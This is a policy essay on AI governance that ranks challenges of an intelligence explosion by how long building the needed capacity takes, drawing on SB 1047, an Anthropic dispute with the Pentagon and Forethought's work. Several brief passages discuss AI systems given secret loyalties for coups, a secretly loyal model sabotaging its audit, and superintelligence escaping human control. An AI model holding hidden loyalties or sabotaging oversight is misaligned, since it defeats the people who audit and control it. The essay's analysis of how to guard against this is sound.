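Neither ruling is reassuring to anyone who wants to give governments new powers in advance. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* traces the power at issue in Washington to a 2018 law on supply chain security. Winter and Bullock describe such powers as intended for use against foreign adversaries, but within eight years the government had used this one against an American company.

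If the California judge is right, officials used a security power to punish criticism. Under the Washington majority's reading, that power may apply very widely. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges suggested at a hearing that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, was enough to justify the label. Every leading model is unpredictable, so any AI company that lost the government's trust could receive the same label. Anthropic makes a similar point in its petition for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

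Winter and Bullock take this danger seriously, so their programme does not expand emergency powers. They also want governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. That rule would not have settled this dispute, however, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses, and part of Anthropic's complaint was that the law had gaps.

Winter and Bullock also argue that many measures help a government protect its citizens without making it much better at threatening them. This is true of a skilled testing team but less clearly true of reporting rules, since the Biden administration based its proposed rule on the Defense Production Act, the same law Hegseth threatened to use. Their argument fails for any standing power that a future president could aim at a single company. Yet that is the kind of power a government would most want in a real emergency, and they concede that nobody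 has a solution.

White House supervision is no protection when the president gives the order. An independent agency might resist, but as a reader of AI Frontiers points out, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A new AI agency probably could not count on independence either.

### Flexible powers and democratic control

An agency that can redefine which models a law covers can keep up with the technology, but its staff are unelected. Winter and Bullock reply that an unprepared government may end up doing something much less democratic. They cite a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the American government will suddenly ban private work on the most powerful AI and build it itself in a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. This is a good argument for preparing for emergencies,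 but it does not show that voters should accept rule by agency in ordinary years, when a legislature has time to vote.

American courts have also made flexible powers harder to use. Until the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* predicts fewer and less aggressive regulations as a result. Congress can still let an agency update a definition, but it has to say so clearly. Elected politicians then have to vote openly for the flexibility, which answers part of the objection but makes it harder to obtain.

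### The threshold in SB 1047

Rules written early may not fit the technology that arrives. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, was more flexible than its $100 million threshold suggests. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that the agency could not have changed the dollar threshold, which would only have risen with inflation.

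The model DeepSeek released in January 2025 was below both thresholds. DeepSeek reported that its base model used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A standard estimate of the computing used is six times the product of those numbers:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

DeepSeek's model used about a thirtieth of the computing threshold, and the reported cost of its final training run was about a seventeenth of the dollar threshold. The agency could eventually have lowered the computing threshold enough to include the model, but the law still would not have covered it because it cost too little to train.

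Leaving DeepSeek out was a mistake only if its model could have caused the kind of catastrophe SB 1047 was meant to prevent, and neither of the bill's thresholds measures that. Newsom made a similar criticism four months earlier in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as larger ones, or more so.

Winter and Bullock's remedy is to let an agency write the whole definition. An earlier draft of SB 1047 came closer to this, and they think legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups. The bill's successor, SB 53, also became less flexible. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments made to address opponents' concerns removed the attorney general's power to adjust parts of the law by regulation. Flexible definitions would help, but legislators tend to give them up to get a bill passed. Training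 staff is safer, because people who knew how to test models were just as useful after DeepSeek's release as before it.

### Capture by the industry

Industry may also gain control of the new body. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation usually ends up serving the industry it covers. AI companies are well placed to make this happen because they employ most of the experts and can offer regulators much better-paid jobs. Before SB 53 became law, its opponents also won amendments that dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

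Winter and Bullock answer four objections, but regulatory capture is not one of them. They mention industry support mainly as a sign of agreement, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic want a bigger role for CAISI and that some companies have asked for compulsory audits. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) presented their strategy in *Import AI 456* as a "third way" between regulating and not regulating. This support may mean that the measures are cheap and sensible, but companies might also support them because they hope to shape the regulator or prefer it to binding rules.

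Parts of the programme would still make capture harder. A government with its own testers depends less on what companies tell it, and protected whistleblowers can contradict their employers. Neither measure helps much if the testers hope to work for the companies next, so this objection remains largely unanswered.

### Preparing instead of deciding

Building capacity can become a reason never to decide. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, then pointed to work already under way, including guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and risk studies by state agencies. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers, so Newsom was citing capacity being built elsewhere as a reason to reject both a decision and the new board.

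Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report, published in June 2025, influenced SB 53, which he signed that September. After a year's delay, California got a law that was better informed but weaker, with no board and no audits.

In 2025, Congress considered a worse version of the same idea, a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years with no federal law to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium and argue that Congress should override state laws only after it has settled on a federal approach.

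Some advocates of building capacity early accept that preparation will at some point stop being enough, but they offer no test for recognising that point. A reader of AI Frontiers objects that some harms never produce an obvious moment to act. An automated system might charge one borrower 0.4% more and rank one job applicant lower, and nobody would sue over either. A government can partly guard against waiting too long by deciding beforehand which findings, or what date, will force a vote.

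### How others react to a capacity

Other people also respond to a capacity before anyone uses it. The best-studied example is nuclear latency, in which a state has the means to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not decided to. Japan has been in this position for decades without alarming its allies. Israel and the United States, however, bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, although American intelligence agencies had still judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors.

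*Influence without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) presents statistical evidence that nuclear latency helps to deter attacks and gives states more influence, but also sets off conflicts and arms races. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) finds that, between 1941 and 2000, states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, another country's nuclear programme if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged, or if the country with the programme was highly autocratic. The reaction therefore depended heavily on what others feared the country would do with its capacity.

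The comparison with AI is loose, since a team that tests models cannot destroy a city, and most of what Winter and Bullock recommend would threaten nobody. But if a government prepared to take over its country's AI companies at a few weeks' notice, rival states might speed up their own programmes, even if the government did not intend to go ahead. Companies might also share less with a testing body they expected to become a licensing authority.

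### The case for restricting AI now

Some people think governments should restrict advanced AI immediately. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. On this view, waiting is a decision to let companies keep building while governments prepare. The companies also become richer and harder to control, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts.

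The worked example supports this position when the default is terrible. If the default is worth −100, waiting makes sense only when *q* is above 0.8. The four-year capacity considered earlier gave a *q* of only about 0.46, even if work started at once, so waiting would be worth −18, compared with 50 for choosing now.

In the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), Winter and Bullock argue that restrictions may do more harm than the risks they address, because research would continue in authoritarian states and powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. They add that regulations are hard to remove once in place. The three speakers also discuss the danger that a precautionary regulator would lack the expertise to enforce its own rules.

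The EU's missed deadlines support the last point well. It also applies to a ban, because somebody would have to detect secret training runs and persuade rival governments to accept inspection. The argument about reversibility is less convincing, because a legislature can eventually repeal a bad restriction, but nobody could undo the escape of a superintelligence from human control. The strength of this objection depends on how likely such an escape is, and on whether a ban in some countries would prevent it or only change where it happened.

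Winter and Bullock also say that sweeping restrictions have no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want them should support capacity-building in the meantime. This is sensible tactical advice, but it does not show that restrictions would be a mistake. Someone who favours restrictions can accept every measure in *Radical Optionality* and still reject its advice to avoid strict regulation for now.

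### The case for leaving AI to markets

Others would leave AI mostly to companies and their customers. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Some history supports this view. Winter and Bullock themselves note that regulation arguably priced out nuclear power, which could have prevented air pollution that has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. They also note that personal computers soon made a 1992 law on home audio recording mostly obsolete. Congress's hands-off approach to the early internet worked better.

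A more moderate version relies on private governance. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. Dean Ball has a similar plan, and thinks private governance should matter at least as much as public law. Both plans still need a competent, well-funded government office to license the private bodies and shut down bad ones, so they are arguments about which capacity to build.

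The Anthropic dispute makes this position more attractive, because a government with fewer powers has fewer to turn against its critics. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's records, Ball and the libertarian Cato Institute joined briefs supporting the company. But the powers the government used were not designed for AI. Declining to create an AI regulator would leave supply chain law, export controls and the Defense Production Act in place, and an alarmed government with no better tools would use them.

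Lawsuits give companies a reason to be careful, but they usually come after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. The market position is therefore strongest against detailed rules for systems that do not exist yet, and much weaker against a government learning what existing systems can do.

### Designs that limit the harm

A government can reduce several of these dangers by giving one body the power to gather information and another the power to prohibit. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can ground a type of aircraft. The law also bars people suing for damages from using the board's reports as evidence, so airlines risk less by being open with the board. The drawback is that the regulator can ignore the board's advice.

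Promotion should also be separate from regulation. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because the two jobs conflicted. CAISI, which has to both test and promote American models, would face a more serious version of that conflict if Congress gave it the power to stop a release.

A narrow mandate gives courts clear limits to enforce. The California judge could rule against the Pentagon partly because the statute defined a supply chain risk and Anthropic did not fit the definition. The Washington ruling shows that judges may still defer to the government on national security, so a law can also require officials to explain their reasons to a company and give it a hearing before they penalise it. In an emergency, officials could act first, but the order would expire within weeks unless a court or legislature renewed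 it.

Expiry dates, known as sunset clauses, have a mixed record. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The government used one of the other two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. By the time that provision came up for renewal in 2015, the public knew about the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

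Sunset clauses can also destroy useful capacity. A law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. Governments should therefore put expiry dates on powers to prohibit, since a lapse in those powers restores companies' freedom. They should fund testing teams and reporting channels permanently, because experienced staff who leave during a lapse may not come back.

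## How the distinction changes which challenges come first

No government can build every capacity at once, so it has to choose which challenges of an intelligence explosion to work on first. It can rank them by asking whether each decision can wait and how long it can put off building the capacity to make that decision.

The first question identifies what the government has to settle now. If the default is terrible, or somebody could lock in an outcome, the government must decide at least part of the matter with the institutions it already has. Slack then determines the order in which it builds capacities. A capacity with no slack needs people working on it today, even if the decision it serves is 15 years away.

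The table below applies both questions to seven challenges. It leaves out misalignment, because even people who would postpone everything else want work on that now. Times are illustrative and in years from today, with a plausible range in brackets. The lowest figure for slack combines the earliest decision date with the longest lead time, and the highest does the opposite. Concentration of power comes first because the decision about it cannot wait. The rest are in order of slack.

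| Challenge | Can the decision wait? | Capacity it needs | Decision date | Lead time | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | No | Auditors and legislators who can check the government's own AI | 3 (1 to 8) | 3 (1 to 5) | 0 (−4 to 7) |
| New weapons | Partly | Disease monitoring, with fast tests and vaccines | 4 (2 to 10) | 5 (3 to 8) | −1 (−6 to 7) |
| Damage to public reasoning | Partly | Trusted ways to check claims | 3 (1 to 6) | 2 (1 to 5) | 1 (−4 to 5) |
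| Sharing AI-created wealth | Partly | A public fund that owns shares and pays citizens | 7 (3 to 15) | 6 (4 to 9) | 1 (−6 to 11) |
| Space governance | Mostly | A body that can rule on claims | 15 (10 to 35) | 12 (9 to 30) | 3 (−20 to 26) |
| Status of digital minds | Mostly | An office that can set and revise provisional protections | 8 (3 to 20) | 3 (2 to 6) | 5 (−3 to 18) |
| Advanced nanotechnology | Yes | A few independent specialists | 12 (8 to 25) | 6 (4 to 8) | 6 (0 to 21) |

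Six of the seven ranges for slack include negative numbers, so the exact order deserves little weight. But ranking by slack instead of decision date changes the order in a way that does not depend on fine detail. Space, which would come last by decision date, moves ahead of digital minds and nanotechnology because its capacity takes much longer to build.

### What can wait and what cannot

Concentration of power is the challenge where waiting is most likely to let a few people take the decision away from everyone else. Forethought's *Our research* summarises a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. They describe leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to them, and developers who build secret loyalties into military systems. A rule against both has to be in force before anyone is able to break it. Governments can refine the details later, such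 as what an AI system should do when a president's order may conflict with the constitution.

A government enforcing the rule needs auditors who can find a hidden loyalty in an AI model and legislators who can see which systems the executive is using. Britain took about a year to produce useful tests of AI models, and the EU took two and a half years to gain enforcement powers, so three years is a reasonable guess for developing these abilities. That may be too low, since Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* also calls for tests of whether a secretly loyal model could sabotage the audit.

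Most decisions about new weapons can wait, because a government cannot sensibly ban something nobody has invented. Autonomous weapons are an exception, since states are settling the norms for them now. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar, and drones are currently much cheaper to build than to defend against.

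Defences against engineered diseases also need early work, but for a different reason. Monitoring for new diseases, stockpiles of protective equipment, and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air would help against many pathogens, including ones nobody has seen. South Korea's reforms after MERS took nearly five years. If governments will need similar defences in four years, and the work takes as long, they should have started nearly a year ago.

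Detailed rules on AI persuasion can probably wait, because they are easy to get wrong and a legislature can amend them later. Waiting to help people tell reliable sources from unreliable ones is riskier, because anyone who comes to distrust everything will also distrust fact-checkers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve public reasoning on balance. In one experiment they cite, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But they also worry that people will become so wary of AI persuasion that they ignore good arguments.

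The table's two-year lead time comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X that lets users add context to misleading posts. It went from a small trial in January 2021 to worldwide use in December 2022. A new organisation without X's audience would probably need longer.

Rival countries have to promise to share AI-created wealth before they know which of them will win, but the formula for dividing it can wait until someone knows how much wealth there is and who has lost out. In CSH's *Leading expert Anton Korinek weighs in*, the economist says that societies should fully compensate those who lose from AI, which is hard to do before they can be identified.

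The means of sharing wealth take longer to build than the formula for dividing it. A commenter on MacAskill's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* points to the Foresight Institute's idea of public funds that would own shares in AI infrastructure and robot fleets and pay dividends to citizens. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most cognitive work.) Alaska's voters approved a similar fund for oil revenue in 1976, and it paid its first dividend six years later. A fund that bought shares early would own more of the industry for the same money if AI succeeded, but would lose money if AI disappointed investors.

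The final division of resources in space is the clearest example of a decision that can wait. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that the first project to surround the Sun with solar collectors is 10 to 35 years away, and thinks it could give whoever starts it a decisive advantage. Forethought summarises a paper by Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse on whether a first mover could lock others out of space. They estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it enables a decisive strategic advantage. If rivals can probably catch up, governments can take their time dividing the resources, but a 5% chance of permanent dominance is high enough to justify having a body ready to rule on claims.

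Governments are not close to creating a body with the power to apply rules on space resources. A United Nations working group is nearing the end of a five-year plan to agree on principles for the use of these resources. According to the United Nations' *Outer Space*, a transcript of an April 2026 meeting, the group planned up to six more meetings and hoped to reach consensus by 2027. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) explains that the principles will be non-binding, though they may become the foundation of international law on the subject. Even if the group agrees on a text, no body will have the power to apply it.

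Some governments may not want more than that. In another United Nations transcript from the same session, a delegation says it sees no need for further legally binding agreements. In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us*, Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue that the space institutions created during the Cold War no longer work as intended, though both are astronomers and say they are not scholars of international relations. Twelve years may therefore be an optimistic lead time.

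The deepest questions about digital minds can wait, but the first legal precedents may come soon. MacAskill thinks societies will probably soon give AI systems some rights for economic reasons, such as the right to make contracts, much as they do with companies. Courts might then apply rules written for business to beings that can suffer. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* thinks the best reason to work on AI welfare now is to avoid locking in bad norms.

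Evidence could also disappear. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers have a financial reason to train AI systems to deny having feelings, whether or not they have them. An office for digital minds could start by requiring companies to keep records of such training. It could also set minimum standards without waiting for agreement on which systems are conscious. For instance, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that any sentient digital mind should be able to express its interests and refuse a task for good reasons. The three-year lead time is based on the EU's AI Office, because nobody has yet built an office for digital minds.

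Advanced nanotechnology, which would assemble objects by guiding individual molecules, could produce targeted medicines or self-replicating weapons. It will probably come late, so the decision can wait, and so can building most of the capacity to make it well, apart from the few experts MacAskill and Moorhouse want. The commenter who wants to avoid bad norms for digital minds also gives a reason for early work on late questions, and it applies here. Doing some of the work yourself teaches you to recognise good work, just as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do. The table assumes that training a specialist takes six years, roughly the length of a doctorate plus a little experience.

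### Starting an institution before settling its terms

Dividing a challenge this way changes what a government should pay for. On space, it would fund fewer studies of what counts as a fair share of an asteroid and more work on how a tribunal would hear competing claims. On wealth, it would spend less on deciding how large payments should be and more on setting up a fund that could make them.

Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, shows that an institution can start work before its members agree on permanent terms. MacAskill recounts that the United States and its partners created it under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent agreements five years later, and these took effect four years after that. The interim terms helped persuade other countries to join because they did not require a permanent commitment. The nine years from interim to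 permanent agreements are the low end of the lead time given in the table for a space body.

Members can agree more easily to terms that will expire, but whoever is strongest when the terms expire can demand better ones. A country that had built most of the industry in space by then might refuse to renew the arrangement. MacAskill still wants major new institutions of this kind to lapse unless their members reauthorise them, which protects against a bad design lasting forever. A space body would probably need both a renewal date and a rule that existing limits on claims stay in force until members agree on new ones.

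Governments could also agree now on a rule that takes effect later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that limits on claiming resources in space might apply only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Such a rule would restrict nobody today, which should make it easier to accept. It would still need at least a small institution to measure the space economy and declare when it had reached the threshold.

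### Challenges that weaken whoever has to decide

Some harms deserve a higher priority than their direct effects suggest, because they make every other decision harder. People can correct a false story online, and a court can clear a backlog. But if people lose the ability to judge evidence, or stop trusting the institutions that judge it for them, they will be worse at answering all the questions that governments have deferred.

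In the opinion piece *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that AI now produces competent-looking judgments at almost no cost, so it competes with courts, journals and legislatures, whose job is to produce legitimate judgments. On this view, verified information and legitimacy then become scarce. The argument depends heavily on the judgments only looking competent. If they are also correct, people might gain more from cheap advice than they lose from weaker institutions.

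Another worry is that people will lose skills they no longer practise. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) calls this capacity dissolution. It compares AI to elected representatives, who are compatible with democracy only if citizens can still understand, criticise and replace them. Repeated reliance on AI might leave a profession unable to do the same with its tools, even if no single decision was wrong. Ordinary tests of an AI system for accuracy and bias would not detect the loss. If a government postpones a question for ten years, the people it relies on to answer it may get less practice at answering such questions in the meantime.

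*The New Pro Se* (2026) offers more concrete evidence from American federal courts, where it studies people who bring civil cases without a lawyer. Complaints that the researchers flagged as AI-written were dismissed more often and ended earlier, so the burden may fall mainly on the staff who screen new cases. Litigants can start using a public chatbot immediately, but courts must first consider procurement rules, ethics and reliability. The study raises the possibility that filings will grow faster than courts' ability to process them. It does not recommend stopping people from using AI, which may help some of them bring good cases they could not otherwise have written.

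AI could also strengthen oversight. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that judges and legislators could get cheap expert help from AI systems in judging whether an agency's decision was right. But the paper holds that no technical system can supply the democratic approval needed for trade-offs between values. If so, AI might repair the damage to expertise but not to legitimacy.

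The earlier worked example shows roughly how much this matters. When each of the four parts of the capacity had an independent 80% chance of working, *q* was 0.41. Suppose damage to public reasoning lowers legitimacy's chance to 60%. Then *q* falls to 0.31, and a government that has to wait loses about 8 points on each question. If the damage affects all six of the other challenges in the table equally, the total loss is 49 points, about half the value of getting one of them completely right.

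On these figures, public reasoning should move up to second place, above new weapons, unless the weapons could kill so many people that the six questions no longer matter. Courts would also deserve attention, which they don't get in any current list of AI risks, because a judge would end up hearing both the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and any future dispute over a digital mind's contract.

### Capacities that serve several challenges

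The same arithmetic favours capacities that help with many questions. If a government has to wait, raising *q* by 0.4 on one question is worth 32 points, while raising it by 0.1 on all seven is worth 56. A team that can test AI models, for example, would help with hidden loyalties, dangerous biology and claims about digital minds. Building such a team could therefore take priority over work on any one of the seven challenges, even though it would not resolve any of them.

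General capacities are also useful because nobody knows which question will come up first or, as Watney points out, who will be in power when it does. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, for example, reports that the American government's June 2026 order against Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, but that the company disabled the two models for every customer within hours. Better procedures for restricting a model might have avoided much of the disruption, whatever the reason for the order.

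Forethought's list of projects, which it ranks roughly by how excited it is about them, also puts general capacities near the top. The first project is an organisation to test whether AI models are honest and refuse improper requests. The second is work to make AI better at strategic and philosophical reasoning, partly by collecting examples of good human reasoning. Forethought thinks this could make AI help with such reasoning available three to six months earlier. Tools for checking claims and negotiating deals come fifth and sixth.

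The advantage of a general capacity disappears if it improves a part that was already good enough. Better advisers would add almost nothing to *q* for space, which mainly lacks a body with authority. If the general capacity in the example helped with only four of the seven questions, it would be worth 32 points, the same as the specialised one. A government should therefore check which part is weakest for each question before assuming that a general improvement will help with all of them.

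### Comparison with two published sets of priorities

| Challenge | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | *Which questions can't we punt?* | Two-question ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reasoning | Prepare now | Study now | Prepare now, ahead of most direct harms |
| AI-created wealth | Not in the summary of priorities | Not listed | Make the promise now and start a fund within about a year |
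| Space | Influence the rules now | Mostly postpone | Postpone the division and start a body within about three years |
| Digital minds | Research rights now | Provisional protections now, details later | Provisional protections now, an office within about five years |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly postpone, but train some experts | Not listed | The same, with about six years to spare |

MacAskill and Moorhouse already prioritize most of the challenges in the table. The largest change is that sharing wealth moves up. They hope for abundance that everyone shares, and they discuss a deal between the United States and China, but they do not include sharing wealth in their summary of the challenges to prepare for. It ranks higher here because a fund takes years to build, whatever formula it later uses.

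They think the most important work on digital minds now is research into which rights would be desirable. The two-question ranking places that research lower, since later researchers may do it better, and gives more weight to preserving evidence and avoiding bad precedents. The difference is smaller than it looks, because avoiding bad precedents requires enough research to know which ones are bad.

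The just-in-time strategy differs most on space. Vaintrob and colleagues expect governments to divide up galaxies only after AI can give much better strategic advice, so they would postpone most of the work. They are probably right about the division itself, but even with better advice, governments would still have to ratify a treaty and a tribunal would still have to build a record of fair rulings.

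Vaintrob and colleagues are writing about what researchers should study, so a researcher could follow their advice while a foreign ministry followed the table. They make one exception, for a reason that resembles an argument from lead times. They think people may need to start working now on how beings of vastly different abilities could live together, even though the answer might not matter until much later, because reaching it could take a long series of steps that have to be done one after another. They are unsure whether governments should begin building defences against later engineered diseases during the early period, but governments should if South Korea's five years are typical.

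Forethought doubts that space governance is important right now, because space might matter only late in an intelligence explosion, and it ranks a proposed think tank on the subject seventh of eight. A late decision date doesn't justify waiting if preparation also takes a long time. But a think tank might take only a year or two to set up, which leaves much more time to spare than a tribunal would, so Forethought could reasonably put it off. The think tank and the tribunal would build different parts of the same capacity.

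### Whether everything becomes urgent

Nearly every question depends on something that takes a long time to build, such as trust or trained people. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports that a common finding of its research on advanced AI is that the tools and plans needed in a crisis must be developed long before it. A critic could reply that if this is always true, distinguishing between deferring a decision and deferring the capacity to make it well is useless, because it replaces a long list of decisions to make today with an equally long list of institutions to build today.

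Which challenges come first depends partly on when each decision is due, because capacity that takes a long time to build is urgent only when the decision is close. Training nanotechnology specialists takes as long as building a wealth fund, but in the table the nanotechnology decision comes five years later, so the training can start five years later too.

That still leaves room for exaggeration, because anyone can claim a long lead time for a favourite project. People who want a government to start building something now should therefore have to meet three conditions:

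- They should name the capacity precisely enough for someone to check whether it exists.
- They should support the lead time with evidence from a similar case.
- They should give a reason to think that nobody will build it anyway.

These conditions exclude many proposals. A campaign to make society wiser before superintelligence arrives is not aimed at a specific capacity. There is no evidence of how much lead time an international nanotechnology inspectorate would need, because nobody knows what its staff would inspect. Software that helps officials draft laws would probably be built anyway, because companies can sell it.

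They also show where the table is weak. The space body does well on all three, since Intelsat and nuclear test monitoring provide lead times and at least one government opposes binding agreements. Auditors for government AI do fairly well too, because officials rarely ask to be inspected more closely. The digital minds office has the least secure place in the order, because its lead time is taken from a body with a quite different job.

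The wealth fund only partly meets the third condition. In spring 2020, the American government began sending pandemic payments to most households within about three weeks of passing the law. A government facing mass unemployment could probably do something similar, so it does not need to build a payment system years ahead. The fund's purchase of a large stake in an industry does deserve early work, because it has to happen before the industry becomes valuable.

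It is harder to say whether anyone would build tools for public reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users in a competitive market will prefer honest and reliable AI models, which suggests that companies will supply them. But Forethought argues that the most promising tools would help mainly by changing incentives, since politicians and pundits would be more careful if they knew software was checking their claims. Everyone would benefit from that, including people who never paid for the tool, so companies have too little reason to build it. This makes public money easier to justify for this kind of tool than for a better personal assistant.

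### What would change the order

The order depends on guesses about how long institutions take to build and when very capable AI will arrive, and either guess could easily be wrong. The next table shows the slack with every lead time halved, and then with AI arriving five years later. A later arrival moves every decision date except the one for public reasoning, because the models that could damage public reasoning are already in use.

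| Challenge | Slack in the original table | Lead times halved | AI five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 0 | 1.5 | 5 |
| New weapons | −1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Damage to public reasoning | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sharing AI-created wealth | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Space governance | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Status of digital minds | 5 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Advanced nanotechnology | 6 | 9 | 11 |

Halving the lead times changes the ranking of space the most. It falls behind digital minds and ties with nanotechnology for last place, close to its position under the just-in-time strategy. Sharing wealth also falls clearly behind public reasoning. Nothing is overdue any longer, but governments would still have to start on the first three capacities within two years.

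AI that worked 20 times faster than people would halve a lead time only if a little more than half of the work was cognitive. That is plausible for auditors and perhaps for vaccines. It is least plausible for a space body, which needs governments to ratify a treaty and come to trust a tribunal. The space body is also the challenge whose place in the order would change most.

If AI arrives five years later, public reasoning becomes the most urgent challenge, with one year of slack while everything else has at least four. Digital minds might also move up the order, because courts and companies could set precedents using today's models, whereas the table assumes that the decision date for digital minds would move with the others. In that case the office would still have five years of slack, the same as the auditors and a year less than the wealth fund.
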